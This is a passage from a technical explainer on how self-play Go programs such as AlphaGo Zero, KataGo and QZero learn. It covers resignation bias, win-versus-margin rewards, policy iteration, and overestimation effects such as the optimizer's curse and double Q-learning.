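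However, the limit applies only to the average. Suppose that 1% of resignations come from a kind of position that the player would win half the time. The true value there is 0, but the recorded average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9. These positions add only half a percentage point to the overall rate of false resignations, so the threshold might not move. The check is also weak because the same program plays out the remaining games. If it can't find the winning move, it loses, and the resignation counts as correct.

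Braun uses a stricter version for chess. It disables resignation in one game in five and accepts a threshold only if the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the false-resignation rate is 2.5% or less. Draws also count as false resignations. The threshold can become more cautious immediately but can relax by at most 0.01 with each new network. Even so, the observed error rate sometimes exceeded the target.

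Braun's program also has to label games that reach its length limit. AlphaGo Zero could score the board at that point, but an unfinished chess game has no score, so Braun runs a final search and records its value in place of a result. Braun checked these labels by continuing some games past the limit. At a late stage of training, the search values had a squared probability error of 0.193, compared with 0.388 for an estimate based on counting pieces. The search values are good substitutes for results, but they mean that the evaluator is trained on labels derived from its own estimates in those games.

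KataGo avoids most of this by never resigning in self-play. Instead, as Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, it searches less once one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, and it records fewer of the positions that follow. Wu reports that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning and gives "cleaner and less biased training targets". KataGo still uses the search's own estimate as the target for a small number of side positions that it never plays out. Early resignation may also make values harder to learn. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports difficulty training small networks to predict winners from Leela Zero's games, and suggests that this might be because Leela Zero resigns long before the endgame.

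### Winning, or winning by more

Even when the rules supply the reward, developers have to decide which part of the result to use. DeepMind rewarded only winning, so a half-point win earned the same reward as a 50-point win. Programs trained this way play moves that give away points when they are ahead. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) calls these slack moves and notes that they occasionally add up until the lead is gone.

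A formula from Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, helps explain why this happens. Their program, SAI, models the chance of winning as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(m + x)))

where m is the expected lead after komi, x is a number of imaginary bonus points, and β is larger when the result is more settled. With β = 1, a 10-point lead gives a 99.995% chance of winning. A move that throws away three points still leaves 99.91%, and a value network can easily miss a difference that small. If the program imagines that it has to win by more than 10 points (x = −10), the same careless move cuts its chance from 50% to 4.7%. SAI averages over a range of such handicaps when it searches, while its network still learns from wins and losses.

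The more obvious remedy, using the margin as the reward, encourages risky play. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5. Another wins by 40.5 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The average margins are −0.1 and +9.9, so a program rewarded for margin picks the move that usually loses.

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a version of the open-source program Leela Zero on 9 × 9 boards to maximize its score. After 1.4 million self-play games it had stopped improving. It then lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, although it was clearly ahead in several games. In balanced positions it repeatedly overreached for a bigger win and lost. It was also much weaker than SAI, scoring 48% against a SAI network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500.

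This was a single training run, and it changed more than the goal. The team divided scores by 81 to fit them into the existing search, so one point moved the target by only 0.012, whereas a different winner moves the usual target by 2. That alone could have weakened the search. New networks also had to win 55% of their test matches to replace the old one, so the team was still selecting for wins even though it trained the networks for score.

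The overreaching fits the gambling explanation. *SAI* (2019) gives a different argument, that score makes training unstable because one point can change the winner. This is harder to follow, since a one-point change barely moves the score but can reverse the win-or-loss reward.

KataGo combines the two. Wu has its search maximize the expected value of

±1 for winning or losing + c × (2/π) × arctan((margin − x₀)/b)

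where b is the width of the board, c is 0.4 for most of training, and x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins. The second term always stays between −0.4 and 0.4. On a full-sized board, a sure gain of five points over the expected margin is worth about 0.066, so KataGo should accept a drop of roughly three percentage points in its chance of winning to get it.

Schmidt and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing values like c, so their method needs only a ranking of results from worst to best. A player's reward for a result is the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for that side than this one. Because these fractions shift as the program improves, the network predicts the result itself, and the program converts that prediction into a value using the latest fractions. If the network gives a 60% chance of winning in 11 moves, 35% of losing in 14 and 5% of a draw,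 the value is 0.60 × F(win in 11) + 0.35 × F(loss in 14) + 0.05 × F(draw), where F is the current reward for each result.

They tried the ranking reward on a small game in which two chess kings on a 3 × 9 board race to reach opposite ends. A program rewarded only for winning kept choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed it, sometimes until the game timed out, and it still wasn't playing perfectly when training ended. With the ranking reward, the program learned slowly at first, because every result earns the same reward until there are games to compare, but it then learned to play optimally. A hand-tuned bonus for quick wins worked faster, but the test scored the players using that same bonus.

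The method still trades the chance of winning against the margin, at a rate that now depends on the player's recent games. Suppose that half of those games were losses and 98% ended worse than a 30-point win. If half-point wins are the narrowest on record, one of them earns a reward of 0.50, and a 30-point win earns 0.98. The program should then give up a certain half-point win for a 60% chance of winning by 30, even if it otherwise suffers the worst loss on record, because the expected reward of the gamble is at least 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.59. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus for winning that would reduce this problem, but someone would have to choose its size. They didn't test the method on Go.

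### Whether AlphaGo maximizes a utility function

A utility function gives each possible result a number, and a utility maximizer takes the action with the highest expected number. AlphaGo seems to fit this description well. The outcome z serves as the utility, and the search compares moves using the value network's estimates of z. The slack moves also fit, since a program with this utility function should be indifferent to its margin of victory.

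The main objection is that a program can evidently play very well by following its policy, without comparing expected results before each move. AlphaGo's policy network, trained to imitate human players, proposed moves without estimating what they would lead to. This looks more like habit than calculation, yet the program was far weaker with a cruder policy. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated within 100 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 GPUs.

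The usual reply is that anything with limited time needs a way to decide what to examine. The policy's influence on the search fades as visits accumulate, and AlphaGo Zero's policy learned from earlier searches, so it in a sense stores the results of past calculation. This seems to explain why the policy helps, but it makes the program at best an approximate maximizer, and the search approximately maximizes v.

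Part of the disagreement is about words. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest value to whatever the program does. Saying that a program maximizes a particular function is informative only if someone names the function in advance and it predicts the program's moves. Assuming that AlphaGo maximizes its chance of winning predicts its moves well where v is accurate. But where v is wrong, the search can choose a move that raises v while lowering the real chance of winning, so "maximizes its forecast of winning" is the better description.

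KataGo's preferences between final results change as the game goes on, even though its utility formula is written into its code. Before every search, KataGo resets x₀ in the formula to the score the network expects. On a full-sized board, a 10-point win is therefore worth about 1.12 when the network expects an even score and exactly 1 when it expects to win by 10.

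## How the policy and the evaluator train each other

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so at first its moves were random and its forecasts of the winner were worthless. The policy and the evaluator learned only from each other and from the scores of finished games. The program reached superhuman play through a version of policy iteration, a method for solving decision problems that dates from 1960.

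### Policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation finds v^p(s), the average result from each position s when both sides play the current policy p. Improvement then makes a new policy that always picks the move with the largest −v^p(s′), where s′ is the position after the move. The new policy has different average results, so the program evaluates again and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

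Suppose Black must choose between moves A and B. After A, three of White's four replies lose immediately and the other wins immediately. After B, White has only one reply, and Black then has one move that wins immediately and one that loses. The first policy picks every move at random.

| Round | Policy to evaluate | Value of A for Black | Value of B for Black | Black's new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
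| 1 | Every move random | +0.5 | 0 | A |
| 2 | Black starts with A, later moves correct | −1 | +1 | B |
| 3 | Black starts with B, later moves correct | −1 | +1 | B |

The first round of improvement makes Black choose A, which is the wrong move. A had a good average only because White was replying at random, and the same round also switched White to the winning reply. The second evaluation accounts for that reply, so Black changes to B.

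For a single player in a fixed environment, each new policy is at least as good as the last one in every position. If the player makes one improved choice and then goes back to the old policy, the average result can't be worse than before, because the improvement step chose the move by that average. The same is true at the next position, so the player can make the improved choice there too, and so on to the end. Each round finds a better policy unless the current one is already optimal, and there are only finitely many policies, so the process must end at optimal play.

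This argument fails in self-play because the opponent changes too. In the example, A's value for Black fell from +0.5 to −1 after an "improvement". But AlphaGo Zero's rules limit games to 722 moves, which allows a different argument. The first round corrects the policy wherever the next move must end the game. The second corrects it wherever at most two moves remain, and so on, so 722 rounds would solve the game if each position's entry also records the moves that led to it.

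All of this assumes a table with a separate, exact entry for every position. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) likewise states that policy iteration is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy when the program stores its values in a lookup table.

### Why the guarantee lapses with neural networks

Go has far too many positions to store in such a table. A program has data only on the positions that come up in its games, and it estimates their values from a sample of results. Unlike changing a table entry, changing a network's weights to raise the value of one position also shifts the values of many others.

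Because the network's evaluations are only approximate, the policy improvement step can make the policy worse. Suppose two moves have true values of 0.30 and 0.20, and the network rates them 0.24 and 0.26. The new policy switches to the worse move. Each such mistake lowers the true value by at most twice the network's largest error, but a player makes about 75 moves in a typical game, so the effects can add up. The evaluator then learns from games played by the weaker policy.

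In theory, training could cycle without improving or lose skills the program had already learned. Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, cite earlier research that suggested both dangers, but report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly and suffered from neither. Their result is experimental and doesn't guarantee that training will always avoid these problems.

### Self-play in Go before AlphaGo Zero

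Go programs were already learning from their own games in the 1990s, with an evaluator and no separate policy. They used temporal-difference learning, which moves the evaluation of each position toward the evaluation of the next one. If f is the evaluation, always from the same player's point of view, then after a move from s to s′,

change in f(s) ∝ r + f(s′) − f(s)

The reward r is zero until the game ends, and f is zero once it has ended. If the program rates position s at 0.4 and the next position at 0.6, it raises its rating of s. The program can therefore learn without waiting for the game's result, but it mostly learns from its own estimates.

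Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used temporal difference learning on games against itself and became competitive with the best human players. In *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), which expands on a 1994 conference paper, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried the same approach on 9 × 9 Go. Go has no dice to vary the games, so they made the program choose its moves partly at random, with less randomness as training went on. Their network predicted the difference between the two players' scores. It needed 659,000 games to become slightly better than Wally, a weak free program.

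Their next network did much better with fewer than 500 weights. It detected local patterns across the board and predicted the fate of each point separately, so one finished game gave it up to 81 results to learn from instead of one. (KataGo's predictions of who will own each point use the same idea.) This network narrowly outperformed Wally after only 3,000 games of self-play.

Training against other programs worked better still. Schraudolph and colleagues trained one copy of the network for about 2,000 games against a version of Wally weakened with random moves. After another 1,000 games against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program, it could reliably beat that program too. Many Faces was playing at level 2–3 out of 20, which nearly disabled its deep lookahead, but the network itself looked only one move ahead.

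Schraudolph and colleagues knew that their evaluator was changing the games it learned from. Changing the weights changes the program's moves, and so the results, which change the weights again. They pointed out that the convergence proofs for temporal-difference learning don't cover this situation. They also found that after about 2,000 games, both the network trained against Wally and the one trained by self-play began to play worse against Many Faces, because they were overfitting to their training opponents.

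Two later programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also used temporal-difference learning and self-play, and reached a weak amateur level. The original AlphaGo was much stronger, but its value network learned from games played by a policy network whose training was already finished. Improving the value network made AlphaGo play better, but the value network did not then learn from those better games.

For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind instead trained the value network on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and repeated the procedure several times. Each new evaluator strengthened the player whose games the next evaluator learned from. Silver and colleagues call this procedure a first step toward AlphaGo Zero.

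It was only half of the loop, because they describe no similar step in which the policy learned from the search. A research group working on Atari games had already tried the other half, by training networks to copy the actions a tree search chose. But the search never used those networks, so it didn't get stronger.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero combined the two halves. Four processes ran at the same time:

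1. The best network so far played games against itself in batches of 25,000, with 1,600 simulations per move.
2. For each position, the program stored the search's move probabilities π and, once the game was over, the result z for the player to move.
3. A training process adjusted a copy of the network, using random positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played a match against the current best network and replaced it if it won clearly enough.

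The search probabilities come from the visit counts:

π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

For the first 30 moves of a game, τ was 1, so the program picked each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits. After that, τ was close to zero, and the program played the most visited move. To add more variety, it mixed random noise into the policy's probabilities at the root of each search, using one quarter noise and three quarters policy. The search could then give a few visits even to a move the policy had assigned almost no probability, and still reject it if it turned out badly.

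In terms of policy iteration, the search carries out the improvement step, since π usually selects much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p. The finished games carry out the evaluation step, because each z is a sample of the value of a position when both players use the search. Training then fits the network to both by minimizing the loss from the previous section, written here with its last term in full:

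loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, and c was 0.0001. The last term discourages overfitting by keeping the weights small.

Take an invented position early in a game, with three moves that received visits:

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,120 | 400 | 80 |
| Search probability π | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
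| Network probability p | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The network valued the position at v = 0.2, and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.93, where 0.92, 0.69 and 2.30 are the negative logarithms of the network's probabilities. If the squared weights add up to 1,000, the last term is 0.10 and the total loss is 1.67.

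Training on this example raises v and the probability of A, and lowers the probabilities of B and C. The policy term's minimum here is 0.75, when p equals π.

If the player had lost, the value term would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and training would have pushed v down. The policy term would have been the same, so training would still have made A more likely. By contrast, AlphaGo's self-play training in 2016 made all the losing side's moves less likely, including the good ones. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned from a separate search at each move, which is a much more specific signal than the game's result.

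After training on enough examples like this, the network proposes A without any search. The next search can start from A and use its 1,600 simulations to look further ahead or find a better move. A more accurate v also makes the visit counts more reliable, and stronger play makes z a better guide to v\*.

The first run's 4.9 million games made up about 196 batches. The network trained on 700,000 groups of 2,048 positions, or about 290 positions per game. If the games lasted 200 to 300 moves, it trained on each position only once or twice on average. That may help explain why it could learn from many positions in the same game, while the 2016 value network had just memorized the results. At any time, the 500,000 games in use covered 20 batches, so the evaluator learned from the results of a mixture of recent players and usually lagged a little behind the current one.

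Silver and colleagues report that after 3 hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play took some account of territory and of which groups could survive, and after 70 hours its games were balanced and involved several battles at once. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that people learn early.

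Within 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat a player that used the same kind of network trained on human games, although that network still predicted human moves better. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee.

### Testing each new network

A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current one. Silver and colleagues chose this margin to avoid promoting networks that were merely lucky. If the two networks are equally strong, the new one wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it wins at least 221 only about 2% of the time.

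The test was also hard to pass for networks that really were better. A win rate of 55% corresponds to an advantage of 35 Elo, so a network with exactly that advantage would have failed about half the time. One that was 20 Elo better would have passed only 18% of the time. But small improvements weren't lost when a network failed, because the test decided only which network played the training games. Training continued from the latest weights, and the next version was tested 1,000 steps later.

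*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which omits the test and continually updates a single network. The latest version always plays the training games. The loss has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's, and v now predicts the expected result, with draws counting as 0.

AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go, so removing the test evidently did no serious harm. The match can't show whether removing it helped, because other parts of the training changed too. AlphaZero trained on groups of positions twice as large and used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips (TPUs) to generate games. It also did not use rotated and reflected boards, which had given AlphaGo Zero extra training data.

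### Why the loop needs an anchor

Temporal-difference learning makes an evaluator's scores consistent from one move to the next, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Suppose training never used the results of finished games, and an evaluator gave every position the same score from Black's point of view. The score before each move would equal the score after it, so the error would be zero and training wouldn't change the evaluator. The policy couldn't learn anything either, because all moves would look equally good.

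Other, less obvious solutions come from choosing any rule for who wins a finished game, such as whoever occupies the upper left corner, and working backwards to a full set of consistent values. An evaluator trained only for consistency could therefore learn the values of some other game. To rule this out, training needs an anchor, a source of truth that neither the policy nor the evaluator can alter. In Go, the anchor is the final score under the rules. Once the values of finished positions are correct, only v\* is fully consistent with best play.

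When values are only nearly consistent, small errors can build up over a game. If each position's value is within 0.01 of what the positions after it imply, the value of a position 150 moves from the end could be off by as much as 1.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by training the value of every position directly on the game's result.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned by playing against another version of itself. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights so that each position's score moved toward the score that a search found after the next pair of moves. The program received no reward for winning and gave finished games no special value. Samuel realized that it could satisfy this training by giving every position the same score.

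His remedy was to give piece advantage a large weight that training couldn't change. Piece advantage measured how many more pieces the program had than its opponent, with extra credit for kings. Having more pieces usually leads to winning at checkers, so the fixed weight tied the evaluator's scores to winning.

However, the piece advantage only partly tied the evaluator to winning. The other weights could still adjust to cancel it out, and even a perfectly trained program would have aimed to win pieces rather than games. Samuel saw the program get worse during long stretches of self-play. He got it improving again by setting its largest adjustable weight to zero, and thought this had freed it from a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change would improve. The evaluator may instead have become consistent in a way that had little to do with winning. The program still reached a better-than-average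 level of play.

### Cooperative and competitive co-evolution

AlphaGo Zero's policy and evaluator each change what the other learns from. Their relationship is cooperative, unlike that of the two players in a self-play game. The evaluator's error falls when it correctly predicts the policy's results, whether wins or losses, and accurate predictions improve the policy's search. The two can still disrupt each other, because every improvement in the policy makes the evaluator's predictions slightly out of date.

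In competitive co-evolution, one side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In a well-known example from 1990, the computer scientist Danny Hillis used simulated evolution to look for a short sorting network that would sort any list of 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

When he tested the designs on random lists, most of them soon passed most tests, because the lists that would have exposed their faults rarely came up. So he evolved the test lists as well, favoring those that the current designs failed to sort. The best design from this version used 61 comparisons, compared with 65 without evolving tests and 60 for the best known design. The tests could become harder, but the definition of a sorted list stayed fixed.

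Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, apply the same idea to a learned evaluator. A generator network produces images from random numbers, and a discriminator network receives real and generated images in equal numbers and estimates the probability that each one is real. If an image is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones, the best possible estimate is 0.75. The generator trains to raise the discriminator's estimates for its own images, so those estimates act as its reward.

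Here, by contrast, a constant score can mean that training has succeeded, because the best discriminator gives every image 0.5 when the generator matches the real images perfectly. The real images keep the discriminator from settling on an arbitrary standard. Training can still go wrong if the generator produces just a few kinds of image that the current discriminator accepts, then switches to others when the discriminator catches up.

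The advantage of making the evaluator compete with the policy is that training actively searches for mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator isn't rewarded for finding positions that the policy plays badly, so training can leave errors uncorrected if those errors never come up in self-play. Developers who train a reward model alongside a language model can use either a competitive arrangement or one like AlphaGo Zero's.

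### QZero: one network and no search

Two projects from 2026 removed parts of AlphaGo Zero's loop to see whether they were necessary. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero on the full-sized board without any tree search. It has a single network whose outputs are Q(s, a), the estimated value of playing each move a in position s. The policy comes directly from these numbers:

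p(a|s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/α)

With α = 0.081, QZero picks a move about 3.4 times as often as another whose Q is 0.1 lower. A gap of 0.1 is small on QZero's scale, where a half-point win is worth 5.35 and a 30.5-point win is worth 8. Any change to the evaluator immediately changes the policy, so there is no separate policy to train.

QZero learns from one move to the next. After a move a that leads from s to s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

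r − Σ p(a′|s′) × (Q(s′, a′) − α log p(a′|s′))

The sum is the average value of s′ for the opponent, plus a bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied. The reward r is zero until the game ends, when the target is just r. The Q values in the target come from a slowly changing average of the network's past weights, so the target shifts only slightly with each training step.

In three initial attempts, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered, although the training loss stayed low. This is the constant evaluator described above. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage, in which the network first trains with the final result of each game, +5 or −5, as the target for every position in that game. With this stage, the network began to learn in all three attempts.

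All three runs with the ignition stage succeeded and all three without it failed, though this is a small sample. An anchor to real results may not be enough by itself, since the failed runs still received the true result at the last move of each game. If early games lasted 400 moves, only about four of the 1,536 examples in each training batch would have carried a real result, while the rest trained the network to agree with its own estimates. The ignition stage put a real result into every example.

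Training took five months on seven consumer graphics cards, one for self-play and six for the network. Liu and Wang adjusted the settings frequently during the first two months and then kept them fixed. Playing without search, the finished network reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, a rank they estimate at 2,000–2,100 Elo.

Liu and Wang describe QZero's strength as comparable to AlphaGo's, but they are comparing it with AlphaGo's network playing without search, which they put at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network, also without search, was rated 3,055, though these ratings come from different pools of opponents. QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, and it used a tiny fraction of DeepMind's hardware, so we can't infer from the gap how far the method could go. QZero does show that a program can reach a strong amateur level on the full board without search in training.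 Whether search would have been a better use of the same computation remains an open question.

### Approximate value iteration: learning from the next position

Boige and colleagues used approximate value iteration to train a value network toward the best value available one move ahead. Training needs no search, and it uses the final result directly only at positions where a move can end the game. If a table stored each position's value exactly, h rounds of this update over all positions would solve a game of at most h moves.

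The program explores by playing random moves, 30% of the time in Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex. This many random moves would badly distort AlphaGo Zero's targets, but they don't directly enter the one-step target.

This method uses a neural network, learns from its own estimates, and learns about best play from games that contain other moves. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad" because it can make training unstable. Yet Boige and colleagues saw no instability in 20 runs on each game. They suggest, but haven't tested, that alternating turns may help. The highest of several inaccurate estimates tends to be too high, and in a one-player problem this bias can grow with each step back from the end. In a two-player game, the sign of the value changes at every move, so an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other, and the biases may partly cancel.

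The AlphaZero-style programs in the comparison ran between 32 and 512 simulations per move. More search made their values more accurate, but even with 512 simulations their errors were larger than the one-step method's.

That comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero. Boige and colleagues measured errors against v\*, while AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of its own imperfect play, so even a perfect forecast would count as wrong wherever the program goes on to make mistakes. Their matches avoid this objection. The one-step program, which uses no tree search, played AlphaZero running 512 simulations per move. It lost slightly at Connect Four, averaging −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, and scored +0.38 at Hex, winning about 69% of the games. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with AlphaZero's 512.

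On 9 × 9 Go, the one-step program trained stably but was weaker than MiniZero, which searched with 200 simulations per move. Its values still improved MiniZero's play in the hybrid program described earlier. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values.

That conclusion may not hold for full-sized Go, which they did not test. A Connect Four game lasts at most 42 moves and a 7 × 7 Hex game at most 49, so information from the final result has to pass back through relatively few positions. When that information moves back one position at a time, learning a game of several hundred moves is much harder, and QZero's failed starts suggest that a program trained this way might need to learn from final results first.

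## Why choosing the highest score favours the evaluator's mistakes

Approximate value iteration trains a network on the highest of several estimates, and a program choosing a move also looks for a high estimate. A move can score well because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so the top-scoring move tends to be overrated. This happens even if the evaluator's estimate for each move is right on average.

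### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Applied to Go, suppose move i has true value μᵢ and the evaluator gives it a score Vᵢ, whose error averages zero. Let t be the top-scoring move and b the move that is really best. Then

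V_t − μ_t ≥ V_t − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because no move has a higher true value than b, and the second because no move has a higher score than t. The right-hand side averages zero because b doesn't depend on the evaluator's errors. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the evaluator overrates the chosen move, must therefore average at least zero. It averages more than zero if the errors ever give a move other than b the highest score. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof.

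The size of the effect depends on the number of options. The table assumes equally good moves and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ.

| Number of moves | Average overrating of the top-scoring move |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 250 | 2.8σ |

If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation σ of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, and all of the roughly 250 legal moves in a Go position lead to even games, the highest-scoring move gets about 0.28 on average. That score corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, although the real chance is 50%.

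The average overrating is largest when the moves are equally good, at 0.85σ for three moves. When their true values are one σ apart, it falls to 0.54σ, and the top-scoring move is really the best 73% of the time. At two σ apart, the figures are 0.21σ and 92%. Smith and Winkler originally reported much smaller overratings for these last two cases, 0.22σ and 0.05σ, which they attributed in a 2007 correction to a mistake in the simulation.

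Errors that all the moves share do less harm, since overrating every move by 0.1 leaves the ranking unchanged. If the errors on different moves have correlation r, the average overrating of the highest-scoring move is multiplied by √(1 − r), so with 250 moves and r = 0.5 it drops from 2.8σ to 2.0σ. The positions after two different moves share nearly all their stones, so a value network probably makes similar errors on them. The policy also helps by steering the search toward a handful of moves.

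### When the errors change the choice

If every score is equally noisy, the top-scoring move is still the best choice available, although the player should expect it to be worse than its score suggests.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy shows when the objection is right. They recommend combining each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about such options. If the true values of moves vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and both they and the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate for a move that scored V is

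m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This correction pulls every score toward m by the same proportion when σ is the same for all moves, so it can change their order only when σ differs. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 0.2. A familiar move scores 0.20 with σ = 0.1, and its corrected value is 0.16. An unfamiliar move scores 0.30 with σ = 0.3, but its corrected value is only 0.09, so choosing the highest raw score selects the wrong move.

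A few unfamiliar moves can cause many bad choices in this way. Suppose 240 moves are equally good and the evaluator scores them with σ = 0.05. Another ten are worse by 0.1 and lead to unfamiliar positions where σ is 0.2. If the errors are independent, one of those ten gets the top score about 70% of the time.

The correction needs a value of σ for each move, but AlphaGo Zero's value head outputs a single number with no margin of error. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. This is a serious problem for unfamiliar positions, because the shortage of data that makes the score unreliable also makes the size of its error hard to estimate.

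The same distinctions appear in discussions of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways in which selecting for a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This is essentially the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. But the inflation grows slowly with the number of options. Among a million equally good options, normally distributed errors inflate the top score by only about 4.9 standard deviations.

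Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because strong selection leads to unusual cases, where the relationship between measure and goal may differ from the one seen in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. A formula that relates its readings to storm damage could work well for years and then fail in a hurricane. In Go, a value network may be accurate in ordinary fights but badly wrong about *ishinoshita*, the rare pattern in which a player sacrifices stones to recapture.

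Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else who has other goals and takes advantage of the measure. An opponent who knows which positions a Go program overrates can steer the game toward them. The size of a typical error then matters much less than the size of the worst error the opponent can reach. (Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal kind, in which acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them.)

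### Overestimation during training

A program can also train on inflated scores. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Its training target is

r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where s′ is the next state, r the immediate reward and γ the discount on later rewards. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that errors averaging zero in the individual Q values don't average zero in the largest one. If n actions are equally good and each has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the largest estimate is too high by an average of

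c = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2. The program then trains Q(s, a) toward a target that is too high by γc, and the inflated Q(s, a) can enter the target for the state before s.

Thrun and Schwartz tested their analysis on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. The method that worked best overall failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or higher.

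They expected less trouble in games, where often only a few moves are good and the rest score too low to come out highest. They also suggested using more actual rewards in the training targets. AlphaGo Zero avoids taking a maximum by training its values on the final results of games.

The bias can be very large when a value estimate is used to compute its own updates. Hado van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, Q-learning's estimate for every bet was more than $22. Each bet returned the player to the same table, so the overestimated value of the best-looking bet raised the update targets for all the bets.

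Van Hasselt's remedy was to choose the action with one estimator and score it with another. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of values, Q_A and Q_B, and trains them on separate experiences. To update Q_A, it finds the action with the highest value in Q_A for the next state, but uses Q_B's value for that action. If an action ranks highest in Q_A only because an error raised its value, it is not especially likely to be overrated in Q_B too. On roulette, this method got close to the true values much sooner than ordinary Q-learning.

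Double Q-learning can underestimate the best available value, because Q_A sometimes scores the wrong action highest. If two actions are worth 0.2 and 0, and Q_A scores the better one higher 80% of the time, Q_B's score for the selected action averages 0.16. That is below the best action's value, but it is the correct average for the selected actions.

The remedy depends on the two evaluators making different mistakes. If their errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and have a correlation of r, a fraction r of the overrating remains. For example, with 250 equally good moves and r = 0.5, the second evaluator still overrates the first one's choice by 1.4σ.

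### Whether more search helps

Search seems like a natural cure, because it replaces one score with the average of many. If each leaf score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two leaves have a correlation of r, the error of the average of n leaves has standard deviation

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the error in each leaf's evaluation has a standard deviation σ of 0.20 and the errors are independent, averaging 100 leaves reduces the standard deviation to 0.02. If the correlation r between errors is 0.5, it falls only to about 0.14, and adding more leaves would barely lower it further.

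More search can make a program more likely to choose a bad move. Suppose move B is really better than move A by 0.1, but the evaluator overrates a shape that appears at every leaf below A, adding 0.14 to each score. Each leaf's score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the program scores one leaf for each move, it chooses A 58% of the time. If it averages the scores of 100 leaves for each move, it chooses A 98% of the time.

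That example assumes that the shared error favors A. If the leaves below each move instead share a random error of 0.14, equally likely to raise or lower the move's score, the program correctly chooses B 64% of the time with one leaf per move and 69% of the time with 100. More search therefore still helps on average, but it makes the program more likely to play the wrong move in positions where the shared errors favor that move.

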